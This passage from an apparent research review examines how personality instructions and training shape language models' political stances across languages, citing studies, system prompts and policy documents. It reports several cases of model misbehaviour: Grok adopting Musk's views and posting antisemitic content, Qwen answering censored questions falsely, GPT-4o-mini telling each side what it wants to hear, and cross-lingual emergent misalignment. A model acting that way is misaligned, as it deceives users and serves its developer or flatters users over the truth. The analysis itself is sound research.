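Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text in the study, but its similarity to English was only 0.621, the lowest of any language in the top group. Its average similarity to the other languages was also low, at 0.509, compared with 0.785 among those languages.

A shortage of Chinese text can't be the reason, particularly in a model from a Chinese company. The default assistant was further from the role-playing characters in Chinese than in any other language, but the features that set it apart were different from those in the other languages.

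Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona includes some rule-following. They cite research showing that Qwen3 models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely, even though the models contain the correct information. Training on a narrow task can change a model's wider character, so training it to avoid these topics may have changed the assistant persona in Chinese too.

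The researchers support this with the words most closely associated with each end of the Chinese direction, such as "adherence" at the assistant end and "really" at the other. This evidence is thin, because two other words at the assistant end are sexual, so the words there don't reliably describe Qwen's character as an assistant. A better test would be to check whether Chinese is equally unusual in models from developers who don't restrict the same topics. If it is, censorship is probably not the cause.

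If the explanation is right, political training can change the character that a personality instruction modifies. An instruction to be irreverent in Chinese would then have to overcome a tendency toward obedience that is weaker or absent in Qwen's English persona. The instruction could look weak in Chinese even though Qwen had understood it fully.

### English personality training in Korean and Chinese models

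Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, found that personality can transfer between languages. They trained ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English dialogues, one for a high and one for a low level of each Big Five trait. They then subtracted the original model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from each copy's weights. This gave them a "personality vector" for each copy, which they could add to the weights of another model built on Llama.

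One of these was a Korean model. To make it more extraverted, for example, they calculated its new weights like this:

new weights = original Llama + 0.6 × Korean training + 1.4 × personality vector

"Korean training" is the difference between the Korean model's weights and the original ones. The researchers also merged personality vectors into a Chinese version of Llama. They then interviewed the models with questions from a Big Five questionnaire and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5. These are the scores for extraversion:

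| Model | High-extraversion vector | No vector | Low-extraversion vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 4.48 | 2.80 | 1.95 |
| Korean | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.13 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture underlying traits, not just English words. The extraversion scores support this more for the direction of the effect than for its strength. The vector for high extraversion raised the score by 1.68 points in the original model, 1.29 in the Korean one and 1.50 in the Chinese one. The vector for low extraversion reduced it by 0.85 in the original model, but by only 0.15 in the Korean one and 0.12 in the Chinese one. The comparison is rough because the original model's scores come from the trained copies themselves, not from a merger.

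The personality vectors also contain more than the traits they are named after. All ten overlap considerably, and the researchers think they share general habits of conversation. Subtracting a low-trait vector from the original model should have raised its score for that trait, but the scores for all five traits fell. Similarly, if the training dialogues for an irreverence vector included American political jokes, adding the vector to a Korean model might transfer some of the political opinions along with the irreverence.

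Of the ten conditions, low agreeableness is the closest to contrarian. Training reduced Llama's agreeableness score from 4.24 to 1.33. At normal strength, the model wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it achieve its goal. At double strength, its answer was nastier, calling the reader "just a pawn in my game", but it still had no political target.

Transfer may also work better from some languages than from others. Kim and Kang (2026) studied this with persona vectors for "evil" in *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric*. According to Yoo and colleagues, the vectors transferred more effectively from languages with a lot of text to languages with little than the other way round. This helps developers who design a character in English, but a character designed in a language with little text may not carry over to English as well, so an English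 test could miss a fault the character has in its original language.

Evidence on other behaviour is also mixed. Yoo and colleagues cite one study in which the direction for refusing requests was nearly the same in 14 languages, and another in which the English refusal signal carried over poorly to four African languages. In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, researchers trained small multilingual models on insecure English text and tested them in eight languages. They report that shared circuits can spread the resulting safety failures between languages.

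### A shared trait with a local target

If a contrarian trait has a shared core, such as a readiness to disagree, and a local target, a developer could estimate the strength of the core from nonpolitical questions and then work out how it affects political answers:

political shift = trait strength × political effect per unit of strength

Suppose an instruction to be contrarian makes a model reject popular opinions about films 40 percentage points more often in English and 20 points more often in Hindi. It also makes the model's answers 20 points more critical of the government in English and 10 points less critical in Hindi. The political effect per unit of trait strength is 20 / 40 = 0.5 in English and −10 / 20 = −0.5 in Hindi. The trait is half as strong in Hindi and shifts the answers in the opposite political direction.

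A developer who noticed only the difference in strength might double the effect of the instruction in Hindi. The answers about films would then match, but the political shift in Hindi would grow from −10 to −20 points, and the gap between the languages would widen from 30 points to 40. If the target had been the same in both languages, doubling the effect would have closed the gap.

None of these studies measured whether a trait's political content changes with the language. Researchers have steered political positions directly, but this sets the position in advance rather than letting it follow from the trait. Yoo and colleagues happened to collect relevant data. Their 50 questions cover topics such as trade unions, abortion and reform of the global economy, and one of their 30 roles is a provocateur, but they used the answers only to locate the assistant persona. Somebody could now compare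 the provocateur's answers about unions in Swedish, Arabic and Hindi to see whom they target in each language.

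## How developers and governments write values for many countries

Text that gives a model its values can take three forms. A trait word such as "contrarian" describes a disposition. A rule of conduct describes an action, such as giving both sides of a dispute. Fixed content lists what a model must support or avoid in one country. The form determines how much a model has to work out for itself when somebody asks a political question in Polish, Hindi or Turkish.

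### How Grok's prompt lost "politically incorrect"

In July 2025 xAI relied on a trait word, allowing Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims. It withdrew the phrase over the Hitler posts but soon restored it. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the mid-July Grok 4 prompt, adds conditions. The claims now needed "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", and Grok had to assume that both X users and the media were biased. Grok could also ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

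These conditions address mirroring more than re-anchoring. A model that distrusts X users should be less likely to repeat what it reads in a thread, but it still has to decide what is politically incorrect in Poland. That could be criticism of John Paul II, which offends many Catholics, or criticism of gay rights, which offends many liberals. The model can cite evidence in both debates, so the new standard of proof doesn't settle the question.

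xAI also had to remove a reference point that it had not written down. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that it should agree with its company and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. A question in Hindi about Indian politics could therefore have sent Grok to the opinions of an American businessman. xAI responded with a line requiring "independent analysis". That rules out one source of opinions without naming another, so Grok's training text presumably fills the gap.

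By February 2026, most of Grok's political instructions were rules of conduct. An unofficial copy of the Grok 4.20 prompt, dated 17 February, contains neither the "politically incorrect" line nor the one about biased media. Under this prompt, Grok must not "blatantly endorse political groups or parties" or defend slurs or tropes about any group, "whether they're a majority or minority". On questions of value that it can't answer itself, it must present the relevant perspectives impartially.

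That last phrase makes the rule easier to apply in different countries. Muslims are a minority in India and a large majority in Turkey, but a model can follow the rule without knowing this. It does have to recognise tropes, many of which are local. In Hindi, for example, it would have to know that "love jihad" refers to a conspiracy theory about Muslim men marrying Hindu women to convert them.

Another instruction in the same prompt may allow mirroring. When a user corrects Grok and Grok is confident of its facts, it should push back, but only if the question isn't political. Grok might therefore push back less against a Polish user who insists that Tusk is a traitor than against one who gets the date of a battle wrong.

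The trait word remained in xAI's marketing. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reports that Musk called Grok 4.20 "BASED" and that he and X promoted it as the least "politically correct" chatbot. xAI may now train the trait into the model, in which case it would not appear in the system prompt.

The February prompt also belongs to the chat assistant, whereas the July 2025 posts came from the bot on X, whose instructions may have changed differently. xAI's public prompt collection may not show whether they did. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated listing of the collection, marks it as inactive and says it was last changed six months before the listing.

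### Fair to which sides?

In the August 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Willison, Anthropic tells Claude to treat a dispute over export controls like any other political topic and give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". A model can follow this instruction without finding a taboo to break or an enemy to attack, so a mistake about local politics should do less damage than it would under an instruction to be contrarian.

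A model can be fair only to the sides it recognises. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures political bias by making the same request about two opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, the paper classes Islam as a left-wing topic and Christianity as a right-wing one. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam.

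This pairing makes sense in the United States, where the left more often defends Muslims as a minority. In Turkey, religious conservatives are the core of Erdoğan's support, so classing Islam as left-wing there would be backwards. In India, the obvious pair is Hinduism and Islam. A model could treat both sides of every American pair equally and still favour one side of the Indian pair in Hindi.

Anthropic's prompts for earlier Claude models contained a rule that is easier to apply across countries. If a user asked for an argument in favour of a position, Claude was to give the best case that the position's defenders would make. Under this rule, a request to defend PiS's changes to the Polish courts calls for the best case that supporters of those changes would make, whichever language the user writes in.

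### "Acceptance" among whom?

The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives models a longer rule of conduct. They should present the strongest arguments for each significant position and divide their attention between positions according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI last updated the document on 18 August 2026. The summary of that update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions clearer guidance on false premises, which matters for leading questions like the one about Auschwitz, but no change to the rule on balance.

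To measure acceptance, a model has to choose a population. Suppose someone asks in Turkish whether the killing of Armenians in 1915 was genocide. Most historians of genocide outside Turkey say that it was, while the Turkish government and much of the Turkish public reject the word. Acceptance among specialists agrees with the evidence, but acceptance among Turks conflicts with it, and the rule doesn't specify whether evidence or acceptance should then count for more. The document does put evidence first on factual questions, but the Turkish government disputes whether the word "genocide" applies at all.

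The document also uses the word "mainstream", which caused trouble in Grok's prompts. It tells models to give the cultural context of "less mainstream" traditions, using the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, as an example. But a jirga is less mainstream to a reader in California than to many people in rural Afghanistan. The sample answer explains what a jirga is, why communities value it and what its critics object to. That explanation is useful to an outsider but would seem odd to someone who had attended one.

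Several other examples come from American arguments, including two on affirmative action. Another has a user ask whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day. The good answer is cheerful, while the bad one lectures the user about marginalised communities. Someone could ask the same question in India or Poland, which also celebrate independence, but the likely mistakes there are different. An answer in Hindi might mishandle the 1947 partition of India. The examples also cover Tiananmen Square and Stalin, but they give a model much more practice at avoiding mistakes about American politics than about Polish politics.

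### What OpenAI allows to change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows the company to adapt its products' language or tone to a country, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must disclose what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything the company has added. OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum.

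The rule on balance and the limit on localisation are hard to combine if "acceptance" means acceptance in the user's country. An answer about abortion would then have to give opponents of abortion more space for a user in Poland than for one in Sweden, which would change the balance. The two rules are compatible if the model uses the country under discussion as its reference point. A question about Polish abortion law would then get an answer weighted by Polish debate and evidence, whether the user asked in Polish, Swedish or Turkish. OpenAI doesn't spell this out, and this solution doesn't help with questions that name no country, such as "Is abortion wrong?"

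The limit applies only to OpenAI's own consumer products. Other companies that build on its models may override the default neutrality, and one example in the *Model Spec* shows a developer telling the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A developer could also tell the model to be irreverent, and it would again have to infer what Poles or Indians revere.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about the company's rules, the *Model Spec*. They largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. But people can largely agree overall even if those in one country sharply disagree, and people who agree that answers should be balanced can have different ideas of what balance means.

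### "Core socialist values"

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

The official list has twelve values, including democracy, freedom, equality, justice, harmony and patriotism. Most of these words could appear in almost any country's constitution, and like "contrarian", they need a reference point. The Communist Party supplies it by deciding what they mean. Waight and colleagues retrained a model on Chinese state media, and when its output described China as a democracy, it used the word in the Party's sense.

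Fixed content leaves a model less to interpret on the subjects it covers. "Patriotism" would normally mean loyalty to Poland in Polish and to Turkey in Turkish, but a provider in China has to apply the Chinese meaning in every language. Compliance is also relatively easy to check. A 2024 Chinese technical standard has providers compile one list of questions a model must refuse and another of questions it must not, and a tester could translate both.

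The approach works poorly for a model that serves many countries. China's list contains nothing about whether Tusk is a good prime minister or whether Modi is honest, so the model returns to its default stance on those subjects. If a developer added a list for every country, the lists would soon conflict. The *Model Spec* treats refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre as a violation, while Chinese authorities censor the subject. Lists written by governments would also protect those governments. A Turkish list would probably have stopped Grok's insults about Erdoğan, but it could have stopped fair criticism of him too.

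### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

In July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

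The order uses all three ways of writing a value. "Truth-seeking" is a trait word, although the order explains it with rules about accuracy and uncertainty that a model can apply in any language. Neutrality between parties is a rule of conduct, much like Anthropic's. The reference to DEI is fixed content, because it labels one side of an American dispute as dogma.

The order doesn't cover how to apply that example abroad, since it concerns purchases by the US government. But a company may sell the same model to an American agency and to the Indian public. India's constitution allows the state to reserve university places and government jobs for disadvantaged castes and tribes, and the major parties support some form of reservation. When answering in Hindi, a model that had learned to treat DEI as a dogma might describe reservations as a partisan project, although the main dispute in India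 is over who should benefit and how much.

One complaint in the order is about a chatbot that would not misgender somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The *Model Spec* includes a nearly identical question about whether misgendering would be acceptable in that case, and the correct answer is a plain "Yes". The question is hard to translate. Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it", so a Turkish speaker can't misgender anyone by choosing the wrong pronoun. Polish marks gender in past-tense verbs as well as in pronouns, which makes gender harder to avoid than in English.

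The order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A political lean that appears in Turkish because of the training text would not be intentional. The order also lets companies meet its transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Grok's prompts show the weakness of such disclosure, because someone who read the words "politically incorrect" in them could not have predicted what Grok would post in Polish.

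### Claude and the World Values Survey

A model that follows a rule of conduct may still have the values of a particular culture. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries differ widely, both as survey questions and as requests for advice, and compared the answers with data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, but on most of the questions they fell outside the range of all 90 countries.

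That last result may be less extreme than it sounds. If the country figures are averages, they rarely come near the end of a scale, because people within each country disagree. If the most liberal country averages 8 out of 10 on a question, many of its citizens will have answered 9 or 10, and a model that gives either answer will fall outside the range of country averages. Claude could therefore resemble a consistently liberal Swede, even if it doesn't resemble the average Swede.

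Pourdavood also gave Claude information about the user's culture. Claude framed its answers differently, but its position on the values did not measurably change for any of the twelve countries he tested. Removing the system prompt produced more refusals but left the values in the remaining answers unchanged, which suggests they came from training. He argues that if people from one cultural tradition write a constitution, and the same tradition dominates the training text, the constitution may entrench existing biases. The test can't show how much the constitution contributed, because that would require a version of Claude trained without it.

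Claude behaved much as OpenAI's localisation policy requires, changing its tone but not the substance of its answers. OpenAI presents this as a safeguard, but Pourdavood sees it as a bias that users can't change. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a user in Ankara can be confident of getting the same values as a user in Oslo, but those values are much closer to the ones common in Oslo than in Ankara.

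Anthropic acknowledged in its study of 20 languages that Claude's constitution does not specify how Claude's values should vary by language. The company doesn't know what kinds of variation users want, and it writes that deciding how Claude should vary would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

### Should the answers differ?

Consistency lets people check that a model treats them alike. If a Greek and a Turk ask who owns an island in the Aegean and get the same answer, each can see that the model isn't just telling them what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini failed this check when it sided with Greece in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish. Journalists and regulators can compare answers this way without access to the model's weights or training text. If developers could explain every difference as cultural adaptation, the comparison would lose much of its value.

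Adapting a model to local norms can also mean adapting it to whoever controls those norms. Models already describe the governments of countries with little press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. A developer who accepted this as respect for local opinion would pass on the effects of censorship to the people who live under it.

One argument for adapting a model's answers to each country is that some questions have different correct answers in different places. Turkey, France and the United States have different laws on what a person may publish about Atatürk or the Holocaust, so a uniform answer would mislead somebody. Manners differ too, and a reply that seems frank in Dutch may seem rude in Hindi. A more fundamental argument is that a uniform answer also reflects particular values. If those values are Northern European, people elsewhere can reasonably object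 that consistency means applying another region's norms to them.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by separating the standard a model applies from things that can vary by country, such as laws, facts and forms of politeness. A charge of corruption against Modi should need as much evidence as one against Tusk, whether the user writes in Hindi or English. The hard cases are those where people disagree about the standard itself. A "balanced" answer about gay rights treats them as open to debate, which will offend many people in Amsterdam, while many in Ankara will object to the space it gives to supporters of gay rights.

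### What doctors, researchers and anthropologists prefer

There is little evidence on how people want models to handle politics, but one survey covers medicine. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers to medical questions should rest on current science regardless of the language of the question, or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with that language.

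| Medical professionals | Prefer consistency | Prefer adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (60 people) | 65% | 35% |
| Spain (57) | 53% | 47% |
| United States (53) | 43% | 57% |

Only the German result differed significantly from an even split, and it also differed significantly from the United States result. Language technology researchers were divided in all three countries, with an average of 61 per cent favouring consistency. At least 75 per cent of anthropologists in each country chose adaptation.

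Bui and colleagues suggest that American doctors may be more aware of cultural differences in medicine. As evidence, they found that the United States had the highest share of medical research papers dealing with culture, then Spain, then Germany. Support for adaptation followed the same order, but three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

Medical studies offer good examples both for adapting a model's answers to each country and for keeping them consistent. An earlier study that Bui and colleagues review tested a chatbot that gives Indian women advice on reproductive health. The scoring rules marked down its dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States, and rejected its breastfeeding advice for leaving out US federal law. Differences in local diet are a good reason for different advice. In another study, models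 judged depression to be less severe when the prompt was in Chinese than in English, although a change of language is no reason to underestimate an illness. No study in Bui and colleagues' review tested whether consistency or adaptation leads to better results for patients.

The survey question also combined whether answers should follow the guidelines of the patient's country with whether they should change with the language. A doctor might want the first but not the second, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires, and neither option matched that view. The survey did not distinguish between changing the medical content and changing how the model explains it.

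Developers can't replace such surveys by asking a model to play the respondents. Bui and colleagues gave 11 open models the same question and told them to answer as, for example, a German doctor. When playing medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84 per cent of the time, whereas 54 per cent of real medical professionals chose it. The models also did not reproduce the differences between countries. A company that asked its model what Turkish users want would risk getting the model's own preference instead.

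Medicine is an imperfect guide to politics because doctors in different countries mostly share a goal. The American guideline estimates fracture risk by combining bone density with a tool that has about ten variables. German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. Both aim to prevent broken bones, so researchers can compare them by counting fractures. Political opponents often disagree about the goal, so there may be no result to show which answer is better.

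A model that adapts its medical advice can also follow a national guideline, which doctors of every party can use. Politics has no equivalent authority, because the government is usually on one side of the dispute. Adapting a model to "Polish norms" would still mean choosing between the norms of Tusk's voters and those of PiS voters. The survey's respondents were also all in wealthy democracies where the state does not punish people for choosing the wrong side.

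## Testing and correcting a trait across languages

To measure what a trait does to a model's politics, a developer can ask the same questions with and without the disposition instruction in each language, and subtract the default stance:

effect = stance with the instruction − default stance

The developer should score the answers on two scales, one from left to right and one from opposing the government to supporting it. A model that takes "contrarian" to mean opposing whoever governs will move left in a country with a right-wing government and right in a country with a left-wing one. The trait's effect therefore reverses between the two countries on the first scale but is the same in both on the second.

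Instructions can also work on one scale and fail on another. Debevc and colleagues told models to be authoritarian and left-wing. With the smallest model excluded, 74 per cent of answers to economic statements pointed left, as instructed. On social statements, only 48 per cent pointed in the authoritarian direction, about what chance would produce.

An instruction may change how strongly a model answers more than which side it takes. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist, the share of economic statements on which it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61 to 21 per cent. The share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent. A test of a trait should therefore record direction and intensity separately.

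The two scales are useful only if some questions distinguish between them. Swiss referendums can be used to score a model on both, because the government and the parties issue recommendations before each vote. In Barmettler's study, DeepSeek agreed with the government on 89.1 per cent of ballots and with the centrist party Die Mitte on 88.4 per cent. With figures so close, nobody can tell whether the model was deferring to the government or was centrist. Questions about a left-wing government that cut benefits, or a right-wing one that raised taxes, would help to tell the two apart.

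### An example with three countries

All the numbers in this example are invented. Country A has a right-wing government, while B and C have left-wing ones. A and C share a language, but A is much larger and produces most of the text in it. B has its own language. Both scales run from −10 to +10, and higher numbers mean further right on one and more favourable to the government on the other. A developer tells the model to be contrarian and gets these results:

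| Country | Left–right: default | With instruction | Effect | Government: default | With instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −5 | −3 | −1 | −5 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 0 | +3 | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| C | −2 | +1 | +3 | +1 | −3 | −4 |

The instruction made the model 4 points more critical of the government in all three countries. It also moved the answers 3 points left in country A and 3 points right in countries B and C. A developer who used only the left–right scale would see the trait move answers in opposite directions and might try to correct this, although the model was treating every government alike.

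Other explanations would produce different patterns. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the effect on the left–right scale and the second is the effect on the government scale.

| What the model takes "contrarian" to mean | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing the country's government | −3, −4 | +3, −4 | +3, −4 |
| Holding a fixed set of right-wing opinions | +3, +4 | +3, −4 | +3, −4 |
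| Opposing the view most common in the language | −3, −4 | +3, −4 | −3, +4 |

Testing country B alone would reveal nothing about the reference point, because B gives the same result in every row. If the reference point is a fixed set of opinions, testing A would reveal it, because the model would become more favourable to A's government. If the reference point comes from the language, testing C would reveal it, because the model would oppose the right-wing views common in A and so become more favourable to C's left-wing government.

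These comparisons need many answers, because the difference between two countries' effects depends on four averages. If each average has an independent standard error of *s*, the standard error of the difference is √(4*s*²), or 2*s*. With *s* at 0.5, that is 1 point, so the 6-point left–right difference between A and B is easily large enough to detect, but a 1-point difference would not be. In practice the noise can be considerable. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated their questionnaire four times, the gap between two languages varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.09 points.

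### Ruling out other explanations

To check for mirroring, a developer can ask each question as a government supporter, as an opponent and neutrally. A contrarian model may contradict the user instead of mirroring them, defending the government to its critics and criticizing it to its supporters. These effects could cancel out in an average, so the developer should report the results for each kind of user separately.

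A developer can separate the effect of language from that of country by borrowing a design from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Jeripity Venkata gave three models ten personal dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage, in English and in the local language, each with and without a sentence such as "I am from India". For political questions, it would be better to name the country under discussion than the user's country, since a user in Warsaw may ask about Modi.

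Developers usually write the personality instruction in English, so they should first test the English version with questions in every language and then repeat the test with a translated instruction. If the political effect appears only with the translation, the translator's word for "contrarian" may have caused it.

The translated questions also need checking for changes of meaning. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 Spanish statements before they examined any answers, so the results could not influence their judgment. The ten statements they flagged accounted for 17 per cent of the movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 22 per cent on the social axis. Removing them did not reverse any of the robust shifts.

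Testing several wordings protects against results that depend on one phrase. For each model and identity, Debevc and colleagues drew their 300 combinations from 134,400 possible ones, so that every option came up about equally often. A test of a trait should also vary the instruction itself, for example between "be contrarian" and "question received opinion". A nonpolitical instruction such as "be concise" makes a useful comparison, because any extra sentence in a system prompt might shift the answers a little.

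Even a modest test produces 7,200 answers if it asks forty questions about each of three countries, with and without the instruction, from three kinds of user and in ten wordings. Most developers would have another model score them, but that model may score against its own reference point and rate an ordinary Indian opinion as extreme. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the scores of two judging models had a correlation of only 0.575. People from each country should therefore score a sample, without knowing which answers came from the contrarian model.

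### Training on a consensus

Suppose the test finds an unwanted difference between languages. One response is to train the model until its answers match. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, by Lucas Resck, Isabelle Augenstein and Anna Korhonen, does this for everyday cultural questions. The researchers start with a user whose identity, or persona, stays the same. A model M receives the persona u, a question x and a language l, and it is inconsistent if there are two languages for which

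M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂)

Here, ≠ means a difference in meaning, not just wording. In one example, a British user who asks about literature gets an answer about Shakespeare in English and about Cervantes in Spanish.

A model can answer consistently across languages and still not follow the persona. If it gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language, the formula does not detect the error. So the researchers separately measured how often the answers fitted the user's stated nationality.

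To apply their training method, C-3PO, they asked the model multiple-choice questions such as "What is the most popular sport?" in eight languages. The answer it gave in the most languages became the preferred one, provided that it gave that answer in at least two languages and no other answer tied with it. If the model had given a different answer in a particular language, that answer became the rejected one for that language. If it had given the preferred answer, the researchers picked one of the remaining options at random to reject. They then trained the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one in every language.

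To measure agreement, they used a version of a statistic called Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of language pairs that gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An invalid answer counts as a disagreement with everything, so a model can't improve its score by producing nonsense. The table shows the results before and after training:

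| Model | Agreement (κ) | Answers fitting the stated nationality | Accuracy on cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

The improvement also carried over to questions without answer options. Agreement rose in 29 of 30 comparisons, though only 12 of the increases were statistically significant. Making Llama more consistent reduced its cultural knowledge and made it respond less to the user's nationality. A softer vote that accounted for the model's confidence in each language recovered most of both losses.

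The researchers define the problem with a persona, but their training questions included neither a persona nor a country. Without that context, "What is the most popular sport?" has no single correct answer, but the training teaches the model to settle on one. With a trait, this could remove the right reference point. Suppose a contrarian model is asked about a Polish controversy. When asked in Polish, it opposes what most Poles believe, but in seven other languages it opposes the foreign press. The vote would train the Polish answers to match those in the other seven languages.

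Languages with a lot of text could have an advantage in such a vote. Even after the researchers balanced the training data, Greek answers differed from Qwen's consensus on 502 of the 1,056 questions and English answers on 281. The consensus answers also matched the United States 4.1 percentage points more often than Qwen's original answers did. But the trained models did not shift that far toward the United States, and no country's share of their answers changed by more than 1.2 points. The researchers warn that someone could use the same procedure to impose one culture's answers on every language. They recommend it only where an explicit persona defines which culture the answers should reflect.

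Agreement across languages is an incomplete goal even for factual questions, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every language. *PolyFact* (2026) compares training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training set, but not the highest consistency. The method that improved consistency most failed to carry over to free-form answers. Researchers can detect consistent errors about facts by checking an answer key, but they have no answer key for whether Tusk is a good prime minister.

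### Steering political positions

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used steering to make Llama 3.1 8B more liberal or more conservative. They gave the model English texts labelled with one ideology or the other and looked for attention heads, small components that pass information between words, whose activity distinguished the two. The best head identified the ideology correctly 90 per cent of the time. They then changed the output of the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total:

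new output = old output + α × σ × v

Here v is the direction from the average conservative activation to the average liberal one, or the reverse. The number σ adjusts for how much a head's activity normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push.

The English answers moved as intended under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but the model often stopped answering properly. These are the average numbers of unusable answers to the 62 statements with α set to 25:

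| Language | Before steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When steered towards liberal positions in Turkish, the model left more than half of the questionnaire unanswered, so its new position is based only on the statements it did answer. A developer who chose the steering strength by testing in English would have seen almost no damage.

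Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, tried to make one direction work better across languages. They rotated each language's activations to line up with the English ones, and then calculated a single direction from politically slanted answers towards neutral ones. The strength of the push depended on the model's uncertainty:

strength = maximum strength × (1 − uncertainty)

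A confident answer therefore got a stronger correction than a hesitant one. (The formula they print for applying the direction would push answers away from neutral, presumably because of a sign error.)

Nadeem and colleagues report that the method brought most languages close to neutral, with less variation between languages than when each was steered separately. Many languages were already statistically indistinguishable from neutral, which makes this result less impressive. The researchers tested the method on two small models and used only automated measures of answer quality. They also acknowledge that using English as the reference may leave an English-centred bias in the other languages.

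Neither kind of steering would fix a trait's reference point. Gurgurov and colleagues' method replaces the trait's political effect with a position the developer has chosen, but even "conservative" is defined relative to an institution to be conserved, as Huntington argued. Nadeem and colleagues' method would bring the answers closer together by weakening the trait. If it worked perfectly in the invented example, every left–right score would be 0 with or without the instruction, so the model would give all three countries equal answers but would no longer be contrarian about their politics.

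Rotating the activations might be more useful for correcting the trait itself, because Yoo and colleagues found that the direction representing a model's persona can differ considerably between languages. A developer could align the directions for irreverence and then equalise its strength across languages, but this wouldn't determine what the model is irreverent about.

### Treating opposing sides alike

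Phan and colleagues used their paired requests to train for consistency between political opponents rather than between languages. Their first measure, sentiment consistency, is high if both answers use similar rhetoric, without extra caveats or suspicion for one side. Their second, helpfulness consistency, is high if the model answers both requests fully. The researchers trained for both because a model can score well on the first by hedging every answer, or on the second by writing propaganda for whoever asks.

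For the sentiment training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on each topic. It then scored the trained model's answers by where they fell between the two, and the midpoint earned the highest reward:

reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the two parts are multiplied, an evasive answer gets a low reward however balanced it is. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. The best of the leading models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 per cent. A different model, GPT-5.5, did the final scoring, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to produce answers that the grader used in training would score highly.

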